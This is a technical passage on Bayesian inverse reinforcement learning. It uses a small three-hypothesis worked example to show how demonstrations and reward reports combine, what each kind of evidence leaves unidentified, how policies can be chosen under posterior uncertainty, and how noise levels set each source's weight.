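| Step | H1: G pays 1 | H2: M pays 0.9 | H3: L pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
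| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Q-value of Left | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Q-value of Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Likelihood of one Right | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.142 |
| Likelihood of two Rights | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.020 |
| Posterior from actions alone | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Likelihood of the report, without its constant | 0.969 | 0.135 | 0.969 |
| Posterior from the report alone | 0.467 | 0.065 | 0.467 |
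| Product of the two likelihoods | 0.714 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Posterior from both | 0.857 | 0.120 | 0.023 |

The actions cannot separate H1 from H2 because their Q-values at the start are equal. More trips to the right would not separate them either, since moving the reward from G to M in this way is potential shaping, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The report cannot separate H1 from H3 because M has zero reward under both. Only H1 predicts both pieces of evidence well. The actions favour it over H3 by 37 to 1, the report favours it over H2 by 7 to 1, and both ratios are unchanged in the joint posterior.

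In the table, the report raises the probability of H3 from 0.013 to 0.023, although it contains no evidence that L gives any reward. The rise occurs because the report lowers the probability of H2, and the other two hypotheses gain what H2 loses in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

Averaging the two separate posteriors would be a mistake. It gives 0.480, 0.279 and 0.240, which leaves H3 with nearly a quarter of the probability even though the expert walked away from L twice. Multiplying the posteriors works here only because the prior is uniform. Each posterior already includes the prior, so with any other prior we would have to divide the product by the prior once to avoid counting it twice.

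### What the order and the map change

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the observer can process evidence as it arrives and use each posterior as the next prior. Multiplying the posterior after the actions by the likelihoods of the report gives 0.478, 0.067 and 0.013, which normalise to the same 0.857, 0.120 and 0.023. Starting with the report and then adding the actions also gives the same posterior. Bıyık and colleagues base their method on this sequential updating, with demonstrations producing a first belief about the reward and each answer to a question then updating it. They also prove that a robot learns most by collecting demonstrations before asking questions. This order helps because the robot can then choose better questions, but it doesn't affect how to combine the answers.

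So far the likelihood has covered only the expert's choices, although a recorded trajectory also contains the places where those choices led. Its full probability is

P(s₁) × Π P(a_t | s_t, R) × Π P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the last product contains the transition probabilities. Neither depends on R, so they multiply the likelihood of every hypothesis and P(A, F) by the same number, and they cancel. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove this for their model, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) drops these factors for the same reason.

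However, an observer still needs to know the transition probabilities. Suppose Right reaches M only 80% of the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. Two successful trips multiply the likelihood by 0.8² = 0.64 under all three hypotheses, so this factor cancels. But Right is now worth only 0.72 under H1 and H2, so the likelihood of choosing it once falls from 0.858 to 0.808, and the probability of H3 given the actions is 0.015 instead of 0.013. If the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, the states the expert reached are evidence about them, and therefore about the Q-values. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis think that keeping a posterior over transition probabilities is often manageable, but that finding the best policy under that posterior is harder.

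As the walk-home example showed, the Boltzmann denominator generally does not cancel. Here it is 7.05 under all three hypotheses, so a program that leaves it out would still give the correct posterior. The mistake is easy to make, and even Bıyık and colleagues' formula for the belief after demonstrations omits the corresponding term, which depends on the reward weights.

### Rewards the expert received

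Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis get close to the joint posterior in a different way, by modelling the rewards that the expert collected. Their basic model draws a reward function from a prior, then a policy that depends on the reward function, and then the actions. In the reward-augmented model, the environment also draws a reward at each step from a distribution set by the reward function. The observer never sees these rewards, so they are hidden variables.

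Hidden payments leave the posterior over reward functions unchanged, because we sum over every amount an unseen payment could have been, and those probabilities add up to one under every hypothesis. The observer can still estimate the payments. Suppose that in the small example M pays a random amount, centred on its reward, with a standard deviation of 0.4. After two trips to the right, the observer expects M to have paid 0.493 × 0.9 = 0.44 each time.

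Now suppose a receipt turns up showing that M paid 0.1 on the first trip. That payment is no longer hidden, and its probability becomes a factor in the posterior:

P(R | A, observed rewards) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a_t | s_t, R) × Π P(r_t | s_t, a_t, R)

The first product runs over every step, and the second runs only over steps whose reward the observer saw. The factor for the receipt is the same Gaussian as for the expert's report, so the posterior is again 0.857, 0.120 and 0.023. Nobody saw the payment on the second trip, and its expected value drops from 0.44 to 0.11.

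So combining demonstrations with reported rewards amounts to using the reward-augmented model with some of the rewards revealed. For a receipt, however, σ measures how much the payments vary, while for a report it measures how inaccurately the person judges a fixed value. The formula also assumes that whether a reward is recorded doesn't depend on its size. If receipts come only with large payments, a missing receipt is evidence, and the probabilities of the unseen payments no longer sum to one under every hypothesis.

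In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's experiments, each reward was all or nothing, with an unknown probability for every state and action. Updating on observed rewards then only requires counting them. With a uniform prior, three rewards in four visits move the expected probability from 0.5 to (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The resulting distribution is then multiplied by the action likelihood. However, the experiments kept all the rewards hidden and sampled them along with the reward function. Policies from the basic model consistently beat the imperfect expert they had learned from, while those from the augmented model did so less reliably. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suspect that the extra estimation caused this. Since hidden rewards don't change the exact posterior, the problem is probably in the sampling rather than the model.

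### Choosing a policy from the posterior

On the original map, the remaining doubt between H1 and H2 does not matter in practice, because Right is best under both. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of learning to bake a cake in one particular kitchen. A robot that will stay in that kitchen can use any reward function that produces the right behaviour there. Elsewhere, those reward functions can favour different behaviour, as the mud and bakery rewards did after the roadworks, so the posterior has to include the true one.

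Suppose a robot faces a changed map with two new doors at the start. One leads directly to G, and the other leads to a new place, W, which is known to be worth 0.75. The table uses the posterior from both sources.

| Route | Return under H1 | Under H2 | Under H3 | Expected return | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct door to G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.857 | 0 |
| Right, through M to G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.879 | 0.689 |
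| Left to L | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Door to W | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

A robot that keeps only the most probable reward function, H1, takes the direct door. Compared with the route through M, this gains 0.1 if H1 is true and loses 0.9 if H2 is true, so the route through M has the higher expected return even at odds of 7 to 1 in favor of H1. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the average reward function gives the same answer with less calculation. The return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the returns. The average reward is 0.857 at G and 0.108 at M, so the expected return is 0.108 + 0.9 × 0.857 = 0.879 for the route through M and 0.857 for the direct door.

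Choosing the most probable reward can also be arbitrary. Given only the actions, H1 and H2 tie at 0.493. Ramachandran and Amir warn that posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, so the highest one represents the rest poorly.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argue the opposite. Their example is a chain of five states with rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always chooses the first. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward chooses the wrong action at the left end, while the optimal policy for the most probable reward is right in every state. Choi and Kim attribute the error to averaging over infinitely many reward functions that don't fit the expert's behaviour.

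The prior causes much of the error in this example. It peaks at the true rewards, which helps make the most probable reward accurate. But it is wide and cut off at 0 and 1, so its mean is nearly the same at the left end (about 0.47) and the right (about 0.54). Still, with a uniform prior the average did even worse and the most probable reward remained correct, so the objection has some merit when data are scarce. Choi and Kim also found smaller losses for the most probable reward in gridworlds where both methods had the true prior. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and small in three others.

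This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which holds on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the posterior mean is exact. Choi and Kim's likelihood allowed for mistakes, but their expert made none, and they estimated the mean with a sampler, which introduced error. I would still use the posterior mean reward by default, but check whether its policy contradicts the demonstrations.

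Neither choice protects against a small chance of a very bad result. The route through M returns nothing if H3 is true, and H3 has a probability of 2.3%. A cautious robot can instead maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share of the posterior. In the worst 10% for the route through M, 2.3% of the posterior gives a return of 0 and 7.7% gives 0.9. The average is 0.689, so the robot should go to W.

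Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the two aims by maximising

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the example it goes to W if λ is below about 0.32 and through M otherwise. The method was also tested on a factory machine. Neglecting the machine usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal, and this risk grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 it sometimes replaced them in the two middle stages of ageing and always in the last. Intermediate values of λ gave a slightly lower expected return but much better worst cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

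The result also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. In another of Brown and colleagues' tests, the demonstration avoided red cells but left their penalty unclear. The policy that maximised the worst-case return still crossed one red cell, because the white cells might carry a penalty too. The policy that maximised the worst-case return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells entirely. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead requires a policy to come within a chosen distance of the best possible return with high probability. If that distance is 0.1, the route through M comes within it with probability 0.977 and the direct door with probability 0.857. W never does, since some other route is always better by at least 0.15.

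Optimising for the worst cases works best when the posterior is accurate in its tails. Bajgar and colleagues compared policies on 100 random gridworlds, using a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. With near-exact posterior samples, optimising for the worst 10% raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the expected score from 112.1 to 107.7. (Scores can exceed 100 because both measures average over the posterior instead of using the true reward.) With their faster approximate posterior, the worst-case score rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the expected score fell from 106.4 to 89.6.

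## What each kind of evidence can and cannot identify

In the example with three hypotheses, neither more trips to the right nor more reports about M would remove all the doubt on their own. This problem is called partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each common kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct likelihood.

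They treat a data source as a function from reward functions to data. Two reward functions that would produce the same data belong to the same group, and data from that source cannot distinguish them. Trips from the start sort the three hypotheses into {H1, H2} and {H3}, while exact reports about M sort them into {H1, H3} and {H2}. One source is less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair the other separates and at least one more. Trips and reports about M are incomparable because each separates a pair that the other cannot.

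Evidence is good enough for a purpose if the reward functions in each group serve it equally well, as H1 and H2 do for a robot that stays on the original map.

In a Bayesian model, all reward functions in a group have the same likelihood, so data can change the group's total probability but not the relative probabilities of its members. If the observer initially thought H1 was three times as probable as H2, H1 would still be three times as probable after a million trips to the right. When the posterior gives one reward function a higher probability than another, a builder should check whether the difference comes from the data or the prior.

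### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Potential shaping starts from a potential Φ, which gives every state a number and is zero wherever an episode ends. It changes the reward for each step by the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Giving M a potential of 1 and every other place a potential of 0 turns H1 into H2:

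| Step | Reward under H1 | 0.9 × potential of next place | Minus potential of current place | Result | Reward under H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to M | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| M to G | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Start to L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shaping adds 0.9 to the expert's reward on reaching M and subtracts 1 a step later. The subtraction is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the two cancel. Along a complete trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the one at the starting state, so the return changes by −Φ(start). Similarly, every Q-value in a state s changes by −Φ(s), which leaves the differences between actions and the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged.

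S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state, moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the expected reward constant. Suppose a bus from the start stops at M or at a new place, N, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for getting off at M and 0 for getting off at N averages 0.5. So do rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, or −3 and 4. The passenger can't choose the stop, so the bus has the same Q-value in all three cases. Under the definition, the reward for an impossible step, such as going straight from the start to G on the original map, can also take any value.

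An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that keeps the same set of best actions in every state. Formally, there must be a function Ψ such that

expected value of [R′(s, a, s′) + γ × Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under R. Ψ is then the optimal value function for the new reward. Raising the reward for L from 0 to 0.5 in H1 satisfies this condition. With Ψ equal to 0.9 at the start and 1 at M, Right gives exactly 0.9 and Left only 0.5. Raising it to 0.95 would make Left the better action. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution are special cases of this transformation, and so is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

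### What unlimited data leave open

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for the main kinds of evidence and applies them to the small example. A step is unreachable if no episode can include it. The rows on Boltzmann-rational actions and noisy comparisons assume that the observer knows β.

| Evidence in unlimited supply | What it leaves open | Separates H1 from H2? | Separates H1 from H1 with doubled rewards? |
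|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any optimality-preserving transformation | No | No |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | No | Yes |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at every start; unreachable steps | No | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start; unreachable steps | No | Yes |
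| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible steps only | Yes | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least the same as for noisy ones, and the scale of the reward | No | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale and impossible steps, and in some MDPs everything except the order and sign of the rewards | Yes | No |

The result for optimal policies assumes that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Even then, an optimal expert gives no information about how bad the rejected actions are. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove this with an MDP in which the expert always takes the first of three actions. A reward function that treats the other two as equal explains the expert perfectly, however much worse one is than the other. In their test on a 16 × 16 grid, even rows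 were better than odd rows, but the optimal policy did not show this. Demonstrations from worse performers, ranked by skill, revealed the difference, and the resulting policies did at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding suboptimal demonstrations reduced the set of rewards that fit.

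A Boltzmann-rational expert supplies some of this information by making mistakes. With β = 2, an expert with reward H1 goes right 86% of the time, but would do so only 69% of the time if L were worth 0.5. Demonstrations from maximum causal entropy experts fail to rule out exactly the same changes to the reward. Economists separately reached a similar result, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits partly to 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar.

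These results assume that the policy itself is known, but an observer usually has only trajectories. Trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational expert also leave the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined. An optimal expert may avoid large areas that it could reach, and the reward in those areas can take almost any value as long as it doesn't make a detour into them worthwhile.

A trip to the right returns 0.9 under both H1 and H2, so even the exact return of a whole episode cannot distinguish them. Scoring the first step alone would, since that step is worth 0 under H1 and 0.9 under H2. Starting some episodes at M would also work, because the return from there is 1 under H1 and 0 under H2. Comparisons of whole trajectories have the same limit, and they also cannot detect a constant added to every return. For example, if Start has a potential of −1, shaping adds 1 to the return of every trajectory,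 which changes the scores without affecting any comparison.

Noisy comparisons of fragments are much more informative because they can include a comparison between taking one step and taking none. If p is the probability of preferring the step, its reward is

R = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

With β = 2, a person who prefers the step from Start to M 86% of the time values it at 0.9, and one who prefers it half the time values it at 0. A noiseless judge would always choose the step if its reward were positive, whether that reward was 0.9 or 90. Mistakes therefore help identify the size of the reward, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on asking each question repeatedly. If people answer inconsistently because they are tired, the formula still gives a number, but it doesn't measure their reward.

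Noiseless comparisons can still identify the ratio between rewards in some MDPs. For example, if a judge finds one action exactly as good as taking another twice in a row, the first is worth 1 + γ times as much as the second. In other MDPs, comparisons identify only the order, which may not be enough to choose a policy. Three outcomes worth 0, x and 1 have the same ranking whether x is 0.5 or 0.7. But a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst is better than a certain x if x is 0.5, and worse if x is 0.7. According to Skalse and colleagues, every other source in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

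### When demonstrations add information to feedback

Exact returns for every reachable trajectory determine the reward except for shaping with zero potential at the start and the rewards of unreachable steps. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert in the same environment can't resolve these ambiguities either, so they add nothing once all those returns are known. Anyone who has the returns and knows the transition probabilities can already calculate how much expected return each action loses compared with the best one, and so predict how often the expert will take it.

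People rarely give feedback like that. They rate a few places, score a few episodes, or say only which of two episodes was better. Demonstrations can then fill some of the gaps. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources X and Y are incomparable, the combined source (X, Y) is strictly less ambiguous than either alone:

1. The combined source separates every pair of rewards that X separates, so it is no more ambiguous than X.
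2. Because X and Y are incomparable, Y separates some pair that X does not, so the combined source is strictly less ambiguous than X, and the same argument with X and Y exchanged covers Y.

Feedback that covers only some states is often incomparable with demonstrations, as reports about M are with trips. Together, the trips and reports separate all three hypotheses. But the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for every true reward. If H3 were true, enough trips to the left would identify it without any report. Skalse and colleagues also point out that, in a fixed environment, most data sources seem to leave similar ambiguities about the reward, which limits how much combining them can help.

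How many reports would complete the picture? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that helps to answer this. For a maximum causal entropy expert whose bonus for randomising has weight λ, every choice of a value function v gives exactly one reward function that explains the policy π:

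r(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

The policy therefore leaves one free number per state. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, a reward function over cells and actions has 400 values, and the expert's policy leaves 100 degrees of freedom. An exact reward report for one action in each cell would then determine the reward. These reports give 100 equations for v, which have a single solution for the same reason that a fixed policy has a single value function. Fewer than 100 reports would always leave the reward partly undetermined. Demonstrations thus reduce the number of exact reports needed from 400 to 100, which is still a lot to ask of a person.

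Demonstrations can also supply the scale that a noiseless ranking lacks. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 would take the gamble above 55% of the time if x is 0.5 and 45% of the time if x is 0.7, so an observer who saw enough choices could tell the two values of x apart.

The remaining ambiguity may not be worth removing. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a way to measure how much loss it can cause. Each piece of feedback is compatible with a set of reward functions, and combining feedback leaves only the functions that belong to every set. For a given task, they find the plan that minimizes the largest possible loss over the remaining rewards, and they call that minimized loss the uninformativeness of the feedback. The table shows the results for the original map and the map with extra doors to G and W, for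 a robot that must commit to one route.

| Evidence | Rewards that fit | Worst-case loss on the original map | Worst-case loss with the extra doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited trips | H1, H2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Exact report that M is worth 0 | H1, H3 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Both | H1 | 0 | 0 |

On the original map, the report has no value once the trips are available. With the doors, it prevents a loss of at most 0.10, so it is worth asking for only if the loss from asking is smaller than that. Lazzati and Metelli's measure does not weight the remaining rewards by their probability, so it is a useful check when the conclusions depend mostly on the prior.

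### With limited data

A source that would eventually identify the reward may do so too slowly to be useful. If L in H1 is instead a bad place, worth either −2.1 or −4.1, the gap between Right and Left is 3 or 5 respectively. With β = 2, the expert goes left about once in 400 trips if L is worth −2.1 and once in 22,000 if it is worth −4.1. A hundred trips, all to the right, would favour −4.1 by only 1.3 to 1. A single report of −2.1 with a standard deviation of 1 would favour −2.1 by 7.4 to 1. Reports are therefore especially useful for places that a competent expert avoids.

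Actions tell the observer more than reward feedback does when most rewards are zero. Suppose one unknown cell in a 19 × 10 grid is worth 1 and every other cell is worth 0. If the observer asks about cells at random, each answer of zero eliminates one candidate, and finding the goal takes about 95 questions on average. If an expert who never makes mistakes takes a single step up from the middle of the grid, that eliminates about half of the 190 candidates, because the Q-value of that step depends on rewards many steps away.

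Melo and Lopes tested a grid of this size, with the goal in the top right corner, using randomly chosen actions, rewards or both. The learner improved gradually with all three kinds of data. They concluded that actions are generally more informative unless the reward is very informative. When they replaced the sparse reward with a shaped version, learning from rewards alone became extremely fast, even with randomly chosen questions. Shaping gives almost every cell a reward that carries information about the goal, but it would not make an optimal expert's actions more informative. A trainer who rewards progress towards the goal may be giving shaped rewards, and a builder who treats them as unshaped will infer the wrong objective.

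Their preference for actions depends partly on their two-level noise model. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses more randomly when the goal is far away, because discounting shrinks the difference between the Q-values. With γ = 0.9 and β = 2, a step towards a goal worth 1 is 1.46 times as probable as a step directly away from it when the goal is in the next cell, but only 1.08 times as probable when the goal is sixteen steps away. A step taken far from the goal is therefore weak evidence, and a report about a cell near the goal may be as informative as many such steps.

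An expert who always starts in the same corner may never enter half the grid, while a person can give feedback on any cell. This is one reason to expect mixed evidence to help when data are scarce. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* found that learning from several types of feedback was often better than learning from one.

### Using the reward in a new environment

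As the roadworks example showed, rewards that fit the same behaviour can favour different behaviour once the map changes. Economists face the same risk when they predict the effects of a new policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of car taxes in Denmark. The country has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data offer little variation for predicting the effect of a lower tax. Researchers inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other tax rates.

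Skalse and colleagues prove that predictions from an inferred reward can fail after even a small change in the transition probabilities. Suppose the bus now stops at M 80% of the time instead of 50%. Demonstrations under the old timetable fixed only the average of the rewards for getting off at M and N, at 0.5. If the reward at M is x, the reward at N is 1 − x, and the expected reward under the new timetable is

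0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x

With x = 1 this is 0.8, with x = −3 it is −1.6, and other values of x can produce any number. The general proof works the same way. Two different probability distributions over the next state give two independent equations, so some reward function always matches the old expected reward and any chosen new one. Demonstrations therefore place no constraint on the expected reward of any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and neither does any other source whose data depend only on Q-values.

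Exact returns are more informative here because a bus trip that ends at M and one that ends at N get separate returns, so the observer learns x directly. They determine the reward on reachable steps up to potential shaping, which preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities. If the new environment has the same possible steps with different probabilities, exact returns are therefore enough to find an optimal policy, while demonstrations from the old environment may not be. A builder who expects the probabilities to change has a strong reason to collect feedback even when demonstrations are easy to collect.

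The negative result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, then taking the bus from a given state has the same reward wherever it stops, and S′-redistribution is no longer possible. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction may not be justified, since a passenger may care where the bus stops.

Restricting the reward to places also brings back a problem with shaping. When the map gains a door from Start to G, shaping H1 correctly gives the new step a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the door remains the best route. But H2 is a reward for places, so it gives G a reward of 0 however the robot gets there. H2 therefore disagrees with the shaped reward on the new step, although the two agree on every step of the old map. Shaping is harmless in a new environment only if the learner recalculates the shaping term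 for each new step, which requires knowing the potential. A reward defined over individual steps would have a different problem, because the step from Start to G was impossible on the old map and its reward could be anything.

Rewards that depend only on the current state allow fewer shaping terms. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials produce a shaping term that is the same for every action. This condition depends on the transition probabilities, so the builder can check it before collecting data.

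### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching the expert on a second map removes much of this ambiguity. On the original map, unlimited trips by a Boltzmann-rational expert fix only one combination of the three unknown rewards:

M + 0.9 × G − L = 0.9

If the observer also watches the expert choose on a map with a door straight to G, the choices fix a second combination, G − L = 1. This rules out H2, under which G and L are both worth 0. The rewards that still fit are L = c, G = 1 + c and M = 0.1c, where c can be any number. Changing c changes the return of every route on the map by the same amount.

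Even a small amount of data from the second map helps distinguish H1 from H2. With β = 2, the expert takes the new door with probability 0.51 under H1 and 0.12 under H2, so one such choice favours H1 by about 4 to 1. The report that M is worth 0.1 favoured H1 by 7 to 1. A reward report can therefore substitute for a second environment, which helps when building one is expensive or impossible.

Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether experts' policies in two environments with the same states, actions and reward identify that reward up to a constant. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, where I is the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the transition probabilities. They then stack the results for all actions. The policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix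 has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the test requires. In a 100-cell grid, watching experts with two different rates of random movement was enough, as was watching two experts with different discount factors in the same environment. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so they also provide a stricter test with a margin for error.

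The test always fails if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the wind. An expert who enjoys windy days behaves just like one who doesn't, because neither can affect the wind, so demonstrations from any number of environments can't distinguish them. This ambiguity can be harmless, since the bonus for windy days doesn't affect which action is best. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask only whether every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment. This holds exactly when observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In a grid with wind, demonstrations under four different wind distributions were enough to act optimally under others, although the reward itself remained unidentified.

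Demonstrations from many environments are hard to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure how much a small change in the reward would change the expert's policy. If the policy would stay the same, demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal the change in reward, and if the policy would change only slightly, many demonstrations are needed. Their algorithm first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most to those it already has. It learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

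Even the right set of environments is not enough if the demonstrations miss states that matter in the new environment, where the expert may visit states that were rarely worth visiting before. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by pooling data from many agents that share an environment but have different rewards. It assumes that all the rewards are combinations of a few common components, so an agent need not visit every state as long as others do. That assumption may be wrong for a single expert with unusual preferences, so asking directly about the unvisited states is safer.

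## Setting noise levels and putting both sources on one scale

On the small map, the two trips to the right favour H2 over H3 by 37 to 1, while the report that M is worth 0.1 favours H3 over H2 by 7 to 1. The combined evidence favours H2 because of the noise levels assumed in the example, β = 2 for the actions and σ = 0.4 for the report. The table shows the joint posterior for the same evidence under other noise levels.

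| β | σ | H1: G pays 1 | H2: M pays 0.9 | H3: L pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.857 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.647 | 0.090 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.569 | 0.415 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.468 | 0.342 | 0.190 |

Lowering β to 0.5 makes H3 2.9 times as probable as H2, even though the expert went right twice. The trips add 1.8β to the log odds of H2 over H3, and the report subtracts 0.315/σ². Halving β therefore halves the effect of the trips, while halving σ quadruples the effect of the report.

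In the Bayesian approach, β and σ determine how much weight each source gets. Their advantage over hand-picked weights is that they describe something about the person, so a builder can try to measure them. Baur and colleagues also count it as an advantage that nobody has to weight the sources by hand, as earlier methods required, but a careless default for β or σ is just as arbitrary as a hand-picked weight.

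### Actions reveal only β times the reward

Suppose we multiply every reward by a positive number c. Every Q-value then grows by the same factor. If we also divide β by c, the exponent in the Boltzmann formula doesn't change:

(β / c) × (c × Q(s, a)) = β × Q(s, a)

An expert with β = 2 who values G at 1 therefore behaves exactly like one with β = 4 who values G at 0.5. Both go right 86% of the time. The earlier result that Boltzmann-rational actions can distinguish a reward from its double holds only if the observer knows β. An observer who doesn't know β can learn only the product of β and the reward.

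A common solution is to set β to 1, which measures rewards in units of the expert's noise. This is harmless as long as actions are the only evidence. But suppose the true β is 2 and G is worth 1. With β set to 1, enough trips will convince the observer that G is worth 2. If the expert then reports that G is worth 1, the report falls 2.5 standard deviations below the observer's estimate (with σ = 0.4), even though it is consistent with the expert's actions.

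Reports in known units solve the problem because they fix the size of the rewards, and the actions then determine β. Suppose M and L are worth nothing and the expert goes right on 86 of 100 trips. The product of β and the value of G is then log(86/14) / 0.9, or about 2.0, so β is 2.0 if the reported value of G is 1 and 4.0 if it is 0.5. Errors in the reports carry over to β. If G could be worth anything from 0.8 to 1.2, β could be anything from 1.7 to 2.5, and the limited number of trips adds further uncertainty.

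To estimate σ, the observer can ask the expert to value the same place more than once. If the expert values M at 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2 on three different days, the sample standard deviation is 0.3. This estimate will be too low if the expert remembers earlier answers and repeats them, and it misses any error that the expert makes every time. A better check is to collect reports about many places and measure how far they scatter around the values that the actions imply.

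### When the person's own scale is unknown

People often answer on a private scale, such as marks out of ten. The simplest model is

u = a + b × R(s) + noise

where a is the mark for a place worth nothing and b is the number of marks per unit of reward. Suppose the expert gives M 5 marks, G 7 and L 5, and goes right 86% of the time. Each row of the table fits both the marks and the trips equally well. The last two columns apply each row to a map with a direct door to G.

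| a | b | M | G | L | β | Return by the direct door | Return through M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.85 |

The first two rows differ only in b. The observer again can't determine the size of the rewards or β, but the best route is the same in both rows. The size matters only if a robot has to weigh the expert's reward against something else, such as fuel or another person's wishes. Not knowing a is worse, because in the third row the route through M becomes better than the direct door. If each place is worth half a unit more than the observer thinks, there is more reason to pass through extra places on the way.

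Watching the expert choose between the direct door and Left would help determine a, because the expert would take the door 88% of the time under the first two rows and 79% under the third. But adding more maps would never determine b. For that, the observer needs the expert to mark something whose value the observer already knows, such as a fixed sum of money.

Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) note in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* that ratings alone also cannot identify how noisy the rater's impressions are. Doubling the returns, the cutpoints and the noise together leaves the probability of every star rating unchanged. The ordered logit fixes the noise at a standard size, so it measures rewards in units of rating noise. β then describes how noisy the expert's actions are compared with the expert's ratings.

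### What economists do with choices and survey answers

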